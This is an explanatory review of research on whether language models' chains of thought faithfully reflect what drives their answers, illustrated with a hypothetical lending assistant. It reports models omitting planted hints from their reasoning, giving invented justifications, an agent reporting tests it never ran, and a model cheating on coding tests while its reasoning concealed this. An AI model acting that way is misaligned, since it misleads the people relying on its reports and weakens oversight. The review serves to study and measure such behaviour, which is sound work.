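The auditor could confirm or rule out the third possibility by reading the raw text, but could not tell any of the possibilities apart by reading only a summary. The auditor could still find out whether the postcode note affected the recommendation by removing the note and running the request again, because that test needs only the input and the output.

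Measuring how much summaries preserve requires both versions of the same reasoning, and the companies release only one. There is no good measurement yet.

Turning a model's reasoning into a readable summary can involve a lot of rewriting. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) presents examples of hidden reasoning recovered from several companies' models. In one, GPT-5 was trying to fix a program and wrote fragments such as "Long-run illusions." and "Ok I'm stuck." among its technical notes. A fluent summary of this work would be easier to read, but it could give a false impression of steady progress.

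### When the answer omits what the reasoning mentions

The evidence is much better on how raw reasoning differs from the explanation in the answer, because researchers can read both in open-weight models. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested 12 such models on 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints added. The hints included a professor's opinion and an answer said to come from unauthorized access to the answer key. Young selected the 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint, then searched the reasoning and the answer text separately for words connected with the hint.

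| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

When the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time. The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 answers mentioned a hint. The type of hint also mattered. Models often credited the professor openly but were less likely to mention that they had followed an earlier answer or a leaked key.

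Many of these answers gave no explanation. Among the models with the highest rates, most of the answers that omitted the hint were a single letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned its way to A, noted that the answer key said C, and replied "C", which left out the hint along with the rest of its reasoning. The 55.4% is therefore not the share of answers that gave a false reason.

Young's keyword search is also crude. The reasoning typically runs to thousands of tokens, so listed words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent" could easily occur there without referring to the hint. The search also missed some answers that mentioned the hint in other words. Step-3.5-Flash justified one choice by citing "the provided answer key", which reveals where the answer came from but contains none of the words listed for that hint, such as "unauthorized" or "leaked". Young acknowledges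 that a more sensitive method could widen or narrow the gap.

A few of the answers gave a misleading reason. On a question about diabetic patients and mineral deposits on catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included evidence for option B, but the model chose D, as the hint suggested. The reason given in its answer was that diabetes dilutes the urine, which Young did not find anywhere in the reasoning. A reader who saw only the answer would have seen a plausible medical explanation and no sign of the hint.

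*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* contains a milder example from a commercial model. Given a geometry problem, Claude Opus 4.8 began its reasoning by recognizing a known competition question and stating the answer, 468, before checking it. Its reply to the user began by placing the points on a number line, as if it were solving the problem from scratch. This derivation does not describe how the model first arrived at 468, though it may be sound and a student might prefer it.

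For the bank, these results mean that an explanation in the answer is a poor substitute for the raw reasoning. They do not show whether a summary would be a better substitute, because Young tested no summaries and no closed models. The raw reasoning is also an incomplete record, since 11.8% of the responses mentioned the hint in neither the reasoning nor the answer.

### Checking an agent's account against its tool calls

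Hidden reasoning matters less for establishing what an agent did. In the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the tool log alone was enough to show that the agent had not run the tests it reported passing.

Such a log is often available even if the provider hides the reasoning, because the customer's own software carries out many of the agent's requests. Participants in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that the log does not cover tools that run on the provider's own servers, such as Google's web search. For those, the customer depends on the provider to report what happened.

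Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, and developers can choose to receive these while the rest of the reasoning stays hidden. In Anthropic's example, the agent writes that it has confirmed that a program never refreshes an expired token and that it is now editing "auth.py" to fix this. It then requests a file edit. The customer's log can show whether the edit took place, but an engineer would have to read the code to find out whether the diagnosis was right.

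## Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

A bank that runs an open-weight model can read all of the model's reasoning. If the postcode doesn't appear in it, the loan officer still needs to know how often reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer. Researchers mostly measure this with a hint test, in which they plant the influence themselves, so they know what to look for.

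### The hint test

For the lending assistant, the test could have these four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint. The assistant reads the file and recommends "approve".
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to another answer, such as "The branch manager thinks this one is a decline."
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switched to the hinted one.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the hint.

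The result is the mention rate, the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. Step 3 is necessary because a hint that had no effect gives the model nothing to report.

Some answers would have switched anyway, because models usually pick tokens partly at random. To find out how many, a researcher can repeat step 1 and count how often the answer moves to the hinted option when there is no hint. With invented numbers for 1,000 files:

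| | Strong hint | Weak hint |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that switched to the hinted option | 200 | 40 |
| Answers that switched to it with no hint present | 20 | 20 |
| Switches due to the hint | 180 | 20 |
| Switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint | 60 | 10 |
| Mention rate before correction | 60/200 = 30% | 10/40 = 25% |
| Mention rate after correction | 60/180 = 33% | 10/20 = 50% |

The correction assumes that the reasoning never mentioned the hint when the answer switched by chance. The correction barely changes the rate for a strong hint but doubles it for the weak one. It works only on totals, because nobody can tell which 20 of the 40 switches happened by chance.

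### The first results

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they showed the models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". When biases like this pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. In their explanations, the models systematically failed to mention the bias and often justified the wrong answer.

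Those models reasoned step by step because the prompt asked them to. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. One hint said a Stanford professor had indicated the answer, another put the answer in fake metadata, and a third told the model it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% and 19%.

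Reasoning that didn't mention the hint was longer on average than reasoning that did, so the models were not leaving hints out to save space. Both models also mentioned the hints less often on harder questions. Their rates were lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The relative drop was 44% for Claude and 32% for R1.

Chen and colleagues expected that training on difficult mathematics and coding, where a model needs its reasoning, would raise the mention rate. The rate rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but then levelled off at 28% and 20%. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints suggested. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

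### Two larger studies

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. When the prompt only asked the model to think step by step, the response mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials.

That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 25% and 39%, because Mehta counted every trial, not only those in which the model followed the hint. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product and did not mention a tag that marked a wrong answer as verified. This trial lowers the percentage even though the hint did not affect the answer.

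Mehta's counts of outcomes are more informative. In the 5,788 trials of the main experiment, models gave the hinted answer 1,281 times, and 899 of those responses (70%) mentioned the hint. But in about a third of the trials, Mehta instructed the model to look for hints and report them, and every response in that group mentioned one. So all 382 responses that followed a hint without mentioning it came from the other 3,819 trials, where they made up 10% of responses. Some of these may have been ordinary mistakes, which the main experiment can't rule out because it had no run without hints. Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "notice" and "note that", which can also occur in reasoning unrelated to a hint.

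The instruction to report hints had serious drawbacks. When Mehta gave it with questions that contained no hint, models reported one in 68.2% of 220 trials. In another comparison, the instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

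*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) counted only cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Like Young's comparison of reasoning with answer text, the study put 498 questions to 12 open-weight models. In 10,276 cases, models switched to the answer suggested by a text hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Parameter count predicted this rate poorly, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

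DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests three reasons for the difference. The hints were more explicit, and the one about unauthorized access included an instruction to use the information. The provider may have updated the model since the earlier test. The judge also applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. Both figures depend on the hints and on what the researchers counted as a mention. Young also compared a single run with the hint to a single run without it, so the results are not corrected for chance.

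### What counts as a mention

To see how much the counting matters, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search gave a mention rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models, which judged the cases that the keywords missed, raised it to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the 69.7% reported in *Lie to Me*. The differences were much larger for some hints than for others:

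| Hint | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in fake metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the keywords and panel alone accepted 883 cases, and Sonnet alone accepted 2. A keyword match requires only that the reasoning mention the professor, while Sonnet looked for signs that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. In the lending case, "The manager leans towards decline, but let me check the income" would pass the keyword test but could fail Sonnet's.

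The choice of classifier also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the keywords and panel but seventh with Sonnet. The same switch moved OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth to third.

The appropriate standard depends on the reader. A bank employee searching the reasoning for postcodes needs only a mention to investigate further, but an applicant who wants to know why they were refused needs the stricter standard. Even with the most generous classifier, the reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint in 17% of the switched answers.

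### Harder hints, and hints in retrieved records

Most hints in these studies simply give the answer, so the model can use them without writing anything down. Anthropic acknowledged that a harder task might force a model to reveal its real reasoning. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each model, they chose 60 GPQA questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four tries. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. A complex hint gave a rule, such as a piece of arithmetic, that the model had to apply to get the wrong answer.

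Researchers measured the share of all questions on which a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted the share on which it chose that answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not release GPT-5.5's raw reasoning, so unless the researchers had special access, some of the 38 points may come from summaries that left out a mention of the hint.

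For complex hints, the difference fell to around zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but its reasoning almost always mentioned them. Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether the other models were unable to work out the hints or were less inclined to follow them once they had to write out the steps.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to catch a model carrying out a complicated plan, but they are less helpful to the loan applicant. A model doesn't need to write out a calculation to associate a postcode with unpaid debt, so the postcode note resembles a simple hint.

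The assistant also gets the note through retrieval rather than in the officer's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026). They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and a request to which those preferences might be relevant. The same information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool call's result. When the answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer.

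All 15 models mentioned what changed the answer less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also mentioned it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when they received a summary. Prompting models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, in some cases because their reasoning mentioned information from the user's message less often.

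The study's main weakness is that it did not show that the information changed each answer. Only 43% to 58% of answers matched the preferred side, and since each topic had two sides, some matches could be coincidence. But chance alone would not explain the gap between the two channels, because the text was identical in both.

### Asking the model afterwards

If the reasoning does not mention the postcode, the officer could ask the assistant whether it mattered. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer such questions, using a method called Thought Injection. The researchers asked three open-weight models for lists, choosing requests that nearly always produced a particular item. For example, Albert Einstein appeared in over 99% of lists of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

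The researchers then inserted a reason for omitting the item into the model's reasoning, and the model continued as if it had written that text itself. The reason was either plausible, such as pseudo-scientific groups having co-opted Einstein's name, or extreme, such as hatred of humans. After the model gave its list, they asked why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. They repeated this 100 times for each of 50 lists and each kind of reason.

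| Model | Item still in list, plausible reason | Reply disclosed the reason | Item still in list, extreme reason | Reply disclosed the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 35.3% | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 70.9% | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 14.2% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The inserted text clearly affected the lists, but many replies gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. The model could have looked up the real reason. At least one reply described an instruction in its private "think" section, so that reasoning was still in the context.

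The disclosure rates are probably too low, because Hao and colleagues asked the question for every sample, including those in which Einstein was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. If all the disclosures came from lists that omitted the item, R1's rate for plausible reasons would rise from 35% to 63% (35.3/56.4), but its rate for extreme reasons would rise only from 5% to 7%. They also counted a reply as a disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Since developers train models not to express hatred of humans, the extreme cases are weak evidence of how models report ordinary reasons.

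Mehta also asked models afterward whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced their reasoning. After ordinary prompts, 99.4% of replies confirmed noticing a hint, and Mehta concludes that models deliberately leave hints out of their reasoning. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the hint was still in the conversation for the model to find when asked, and the question suggested that there was one.

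The replies acknowledged the hint's influence less often. Of the 382 responses that had followed a hint without mentioning it, Mehta classified 317 as denials in the follow-up. This is compatible with the 99.4% only if most of those replies confirmed the hint but denied that it influenced the answer. A loan officer who asked about the postcode might similarly be told that the note was in the file but did not affect the recommendation.

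### Influences that nobody planted

Anthropic describes its hint tests as somewhat contrived, since real questions do not normally come with the answer attached. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences on ordinary decisions about loans, job applicants and university admissions. A language model read some of the applications and proposed attributes that might affect a decision. For each attribute, it wrote two versions of an application, one with the attribute and one without. The researchers then compared seven models' decisions on the two versions.

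The test allowed for chance by counting changes in both directions. If an attribute has no effect, about as many decisions should change from approval to refusal as the reverse. Across 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as belonging to a minority religion, which amounts to roughly 90 more changes towards approval than away from it. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

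In one pair of applications with identical finances, the reasoning described the applicant's debt relative to income as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by a good credit record in the other. Each explanation is plausible alone, and only comparing them gives a reason to doubt either. But the overall effect is small, and the change in any single pair could be accidental.

Models can also give inconsistent reasoning when nobody edits the facts. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Its reasoning for one question compared their hemispheres, while its reasoning for the other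 was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

The researchers tested 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched its general tendency to answer yes or no to that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, and was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1.

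Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 therefore look almost faultless on this test, although their reasoning left out most hints in Anthropic's hint test. Both results can hold because the hint test counts omissions only among answers that a hint changed, while this test counts severe inconsistencies among all questions. A model that is rarely influenced can do well on this test even if its reasoning never mentions the influences that do affect it.

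Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the inconsistencies as a sign that the model writes its reasoning to justify an answer it already favoured. They acknowledge that the order of the names might instead change which facts the model recalls. In that case, the reasoning might accurately reflect how the model reached each answer, even though the two answers contradict each other.

### The dispute over omissions

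Some critics think that researchers draw too much from all this. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist points out that people also leave out many of the influences on their decisions, some of which they don't know about. If a question is easy, a model may settle on the answer before it writes any reasoning, so the reasoning was never going to contain everything that mattered. The essay argues that reading the chain of thought is still an unusually good way to learn about a model, because it is in plain language and the model uses it in its work. (nostalgebraist later withdrew the essay's description of the study by Turpin and colleagues, but not its conclusion.)

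The comparison with people is fair, and an omission in a hint test is not evidence of a lie. But an omission is a practical problem whether or not anyone intended to hide the reason. If a loan officer refuses an application because of the postcode and records only the missed payments, the applicant doesn't learn the real reason. Some models also did more than omit an influence. When Anthropic rewarded models for following wrong hints, they often made up a case for the wrong answer in their reasoning.

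*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* examined the dispute by having three small models generate their reasoning many times and measuring how often at least one of several attempts mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure for gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 90% with 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was an answer in metadata, extra attempts made little difference for any of the models. The paper treats the result for the professor's opinion as a sign of incomplete reasoning, in which the influence is available to the model but not always written down.

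That interpretation is reasonable, but the 90% is less reassuring than it seems, because the loan officer normally sees only one attempt. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%.

### Predicting behaviour from the explanation

A counterfactual test checks whether a model behaves as its explanation implies when the input changes. Under this test, an omission counts against an explanation only if it leads the reader to a wrong prediction. For example, a loan officer who read that the assistant recommended "decline" because of missed payments would expect it to recommend "approve" if the same applicant had a clean payment history. In the invented figures, it would still recommend "decline" 60% of the time.

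In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use a second language model, the "simulator", to read the first model's reasoning. Given a question and the first model's reasoning and answer, the simulator predicts how that model will answer a changed version of the question. It also makes the prediction without the reasoning. Comparing the two predictions shows whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator.

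With planted hints, the changed question is the original question with the hint removed. The score accounts for both omissions and false reports. Suppose the simulator detects 90% of the cases in which a hint changed the answer, but correctly identifies only 40% of the cases in which it did not. The score is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, which is 0.6. If the reasoning always said the hint changed the answer, a simulator that relied on it would identify none of the cases in which the hint made no difference, and would score 0. Such a measure would penalize the false reports that Mehta's instruction produced.

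Hase and Potts then trained models to write reasoning that made the simulator's predictions more accurate. For planted hints, the training raised the score by 35 points, but the improvement did not extend to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one. For more general changes, such as asking a similar question about different things, the training raised the simulator's accuracy by only 2 points. The two measures differ, but the contrast suggests that a model can learn to report planted hints without its reasoning becoming much more useful for predicting its behaviour elsewhere.

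*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied counterfactual tests to unexpected behaviour in real conversations. In one, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some code. In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers. Its inputs were called "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the maximum. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 of 30 responses, so the names had evidently misled the model. Another AI model carried out investigations like this for about $1 to $2 each.

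The researchers also trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, and the predictions improved substantially. To test whether the models were drawing on knowledge of their own workings, the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no sign that either had information about itself that an outsider lacked. Karvonen and colleagues add that anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, so they don't need the model's prediction.

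## Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Suppose the loan officer reads the lending assistant's full chain of thought and finds that it mentions every record that influenced the model, including the postcode note, the missed payments and the applicant's income. The model may still have settled on "decline" as soon as it had processed the file, and would have given the same answer without any reasoning. In another case, the note may lead the model to write "this applicant is high risk", and that sentence may then produce the refusal, although the reasoning never mentions a postcode.

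Mention rates cannot distinguish these cases, because they measure only what the reasoning contains. To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, researchers have to change the reasoning, or have the model write it again, and check whether the answer changes.

### Two routes from the prompt to the answer

When a model calculates its answer (A), the prompt (P) and the chain of thought (C) are both in the context, so information can reach the answer through the chain of thought or directly from the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* defines faithful reasoning as reasoning in which the relevant information goes through the chain of thought, and sets three conditions for it.

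- Sufficiency means that the chain of thought determines the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the reasoning alone makes "decline" 90% likely, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it leaves "approve" and "decline" equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit.
- Completeness, as described earlier, means that the prompt adds little beyond the chain of thought. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
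- Necessity means that changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

A chain of thought can meet one condition and fail another. Reasoning about missed payments may be sufficient but not necessary if it predicts "decline" perfectly but the model answers directly from the file. The sentence "this applicant is high risk" may be necessary but leave out the postcode's influence. An assistant that declined every applicant would trivially meet the completeness condition, because no detail of the file would help predict its answer.

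The paper measures sufficiency by having a separate model predict the answer from the reasoning. For the other two conditions, it either blocks the answer's access to one part of the context or calculates how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each part. The researchers checked these measures on two models whose reasoning acknowledged answer-changing hints 89.4% and 54.3% of the time. Most of the measures ranked the models as expected, but the one that tests necessity by blocking access to the reasoning reversed the order. The sensitivity measure ranked them correctly, although it only approximates the effect of rewriting the reasoning.

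Training can change whether the information behind an answer passes through the written reasoning. In one experiment, models had to repair faulty programs but could cheat by writing a table of the expected test results. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model often cheated, and its reasoning almost never revealed it. When the researchers changed the training so that only the chain-of-thought tokens directly shaped the weights, the model still cheated, but its reasoning revealed this much more often.

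### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known tests of whether a model's reasoning is necessary for its answer. They edited the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model in four ways, which they illustrate with the question "5! equals what?" The model writes out 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 and gets 120.

| Edit | Result | What it can show | What it cannot show |
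|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after "1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5" and ask for the answer | Answers changed often on some tasks and rarely on others | Whether the model would already give the same answer at that point | Whether the reasoning leaves out an influence |
| Change 120 to 100 and let the model continue | Much the same pattern | That the model uses the text, if its answer follows the mistake | That it ignores the text, if its answer stays the same, since it may have corrected the mistake |
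| Reword the steps | Accuracy hardly changed | That the benefit does not come from exact wording | That the steps describe the model's computation |
| Replace all the reasoning with dots | No gain over answering directly | That extra tokens alone did not help this model | That they would not help another model |

For the first edit, the researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Reasoning could also affect answers with little gain in accuracy. Answers on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, depended second most on the reasoning, but accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%.

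In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model then calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the correct figure, so the model must have relied on the altered text.

Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could more often answer correctly without writing out any reasoning.

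The result for dots no longer holds for many newer models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations and asked for an immediate answer. It solved 31% of them, but 61% when meaningless dots separated the question from the answer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found that irrelevant text improved many models' scores by up to 13 percentage points, though written reasoning improved them more. A chain of thought can therefore improve an answer partly by letting the model do computation that the words don't describe.

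An unchanged answer is also ambiguous if the file and the reasoning are each enough to produce "decline", as with the two records of one debt. Lanham and colleagues don't treat any of their tests as conclusive, because they could not independently observe how the model reached its answers.

Editing tests can disagree with hint tests about the same response. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* took responses that had failed a hint test because their reasoning did not mention the hint, and replaced the reasoning with dots. For one small Llama model and a professor's hint, this changed the answer in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. In those cases, the reasoning affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

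The same paper used causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a direct part and a part that passes through an intermediate step. It found that reasoning can carry some of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The bank could test the postcode note for this by saving reasoning that the assistant wrote with the note in the file, then deleting the note and having the assistant answer from the saved reasoning. If the assistant is still more likely to answer "decline" than when it uses reasoning written without the note, some of the note's influence passed through the reasoning.

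### How much one step changes the answer

Editing tests mostly judge the reasoning as a whole. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured individual steps, using a quantity from reinforcement learning called advantage:

advantage of a step = P(final answer, continuing after the step) − P(final answer, continuing before the step)

The "final answer" is the one the model originally gave, right or wrong. To estimate the two probabilities, the researchers had the model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached that answer.

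Their main example comes from a competition geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences look like routine self-checks, but the first had no effect on the probability of reaching the final answer. The second led the model to a wrong sign in the point's position and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

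With 50 completions per point, chance can easily move an estimate by 0.1. The researchers therefore looked for lasting jumps, and called a step "consequential" only if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than 0.1. Only about 2% of steps were consequential when Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, answered mathematics problems with its "thinking" mode off. The share was even lower with thinking mode on.

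Du and colleagues also tested whether a reader could pick out these steps. They had four language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, rate the importance of each step from the text. The best model did better than chance, but it scored only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements, or a sixth on a dataset kept for testing. Training models specifically for this task helped, mainly with wrong answers. The table shows how often these trained models were right about the 0.5% of steps they rated most important.

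| Original answer | Flagged steps that were consequential | Approximate limit set by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55% to 60% | 61% |
| Correct | 8% to 16% | 72% |

When the answer is wrong, the consequential step may be easier to spot partly because it is often the one that states the answer. The researchers did not test the strongest current models as judges, which might do better. But for correct answers, training a larger judge hardly helped, which suggests that the text contains little of the information needed. A loan officer who picks out the sentence that seems decisive could easily be wrong.

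A step can be essential even if its advantage is low. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly every time. Each intermediate result may be essential, but no step raises the probability of the right answer, because the model would have written an equivalent step anyway. This weakens their claim that problems with a high probability of success from the first step are "effectively solved before the response begins". The estimated probability includes the effect of all the reasoning the model goes on to write, so a high value shows only that the model reliably reaches the answer.

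The same limit affects their test with hints. Qwen3-1.7B judged whether the writers of 100 personal stories were in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of responses had at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. The hint made the outcome almost certain from the start, so even steps that mentioned the hint had no measurable effect. But the model might still have needed to write some reasoning to follow the hint.

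In the invented lending figures, the assistant recommends "decline" in 90% of runs that start from the beginning of the reasoning. No step could raise that probability by more than 10 percentage points unless an earlier step had lowered it, so the reasoning might contain no consequential steps. Yet deleting the postcode note from the file lowers the probability to 35%. Advantage measures how much a sentence adds to the probability when the file is held fixed, so it cannot show which record in the file mattered.

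### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined how early two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, settle on an answer. At many points in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways. They used a probe on the model's internal state. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. Finally, they had a separate language model read the text so far and name an answer only if the reasoning had indicated one.

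On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the first two methods could often predict the answer long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions usually take several steps, all three improved at more similar rates. The researchers compared how quickly the probe and the reader became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A difference near 0 between these rates means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it.

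| Model | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (several steps) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

One recall question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe assigned R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's estimate did not change. On a question about the programming language Python, R1's reasoning first favoured the answer for Python 2, then changed course after identifying the question as one about Python 3. The probe's estimate shifted at about the same time.

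Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern "performative", which suggests pretence. A milder reading also fits. A careful writer may weigh every option before stating a conclusion, and the reader in this test had to wait until the text indicated an answer. Some of the later reasoning may also be a check that confirmed the answer. Still, there is strong evidence that the extra text often doesn't change the answer. Stopping R1 on MMLU-Redux as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% would have used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy.

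Such text can still mislead a reader about how close a decision was. If the lending assistant writes "borderline" when "decline" is already almost certain, the officer may think one more document could change the outcome.

Signs of doubt carry some information. The researchers counted instances of backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realization in R1's reasoning, and found them about twice as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence was low at some point as in those where it stayed above 90%. But they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's estimate, so an officer cannot treat each "wait" as a change of mind.

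### When the model needs the written steps

The contrast between easy and hard questions supports the main argument for reading chains of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base this argument on the design of the Transformer, the type of network used in nearly all leading language models. For each token, information passes through a fixed number of layers in order. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and then processes it. A long calculation in which each step needs the previous result must therefore pass through the text at some point.

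Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. "Opaque serial depth" is the longest sequence of basic operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out between two pieces of readable text. For Google's Gemma 3 models at the maximum text length, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the text length adds only 8 operations to the smallest model's bound. Thousands of operations could still allow a good deal of unwritten work, but the bounds do not show how much of it a model does.

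The limit also depends on the model's design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) predicts that a related measure will grow slowly as standard Transformers get larger. The measure could rise sharply in designs that pass internal numbers instead of words from one step to the next.

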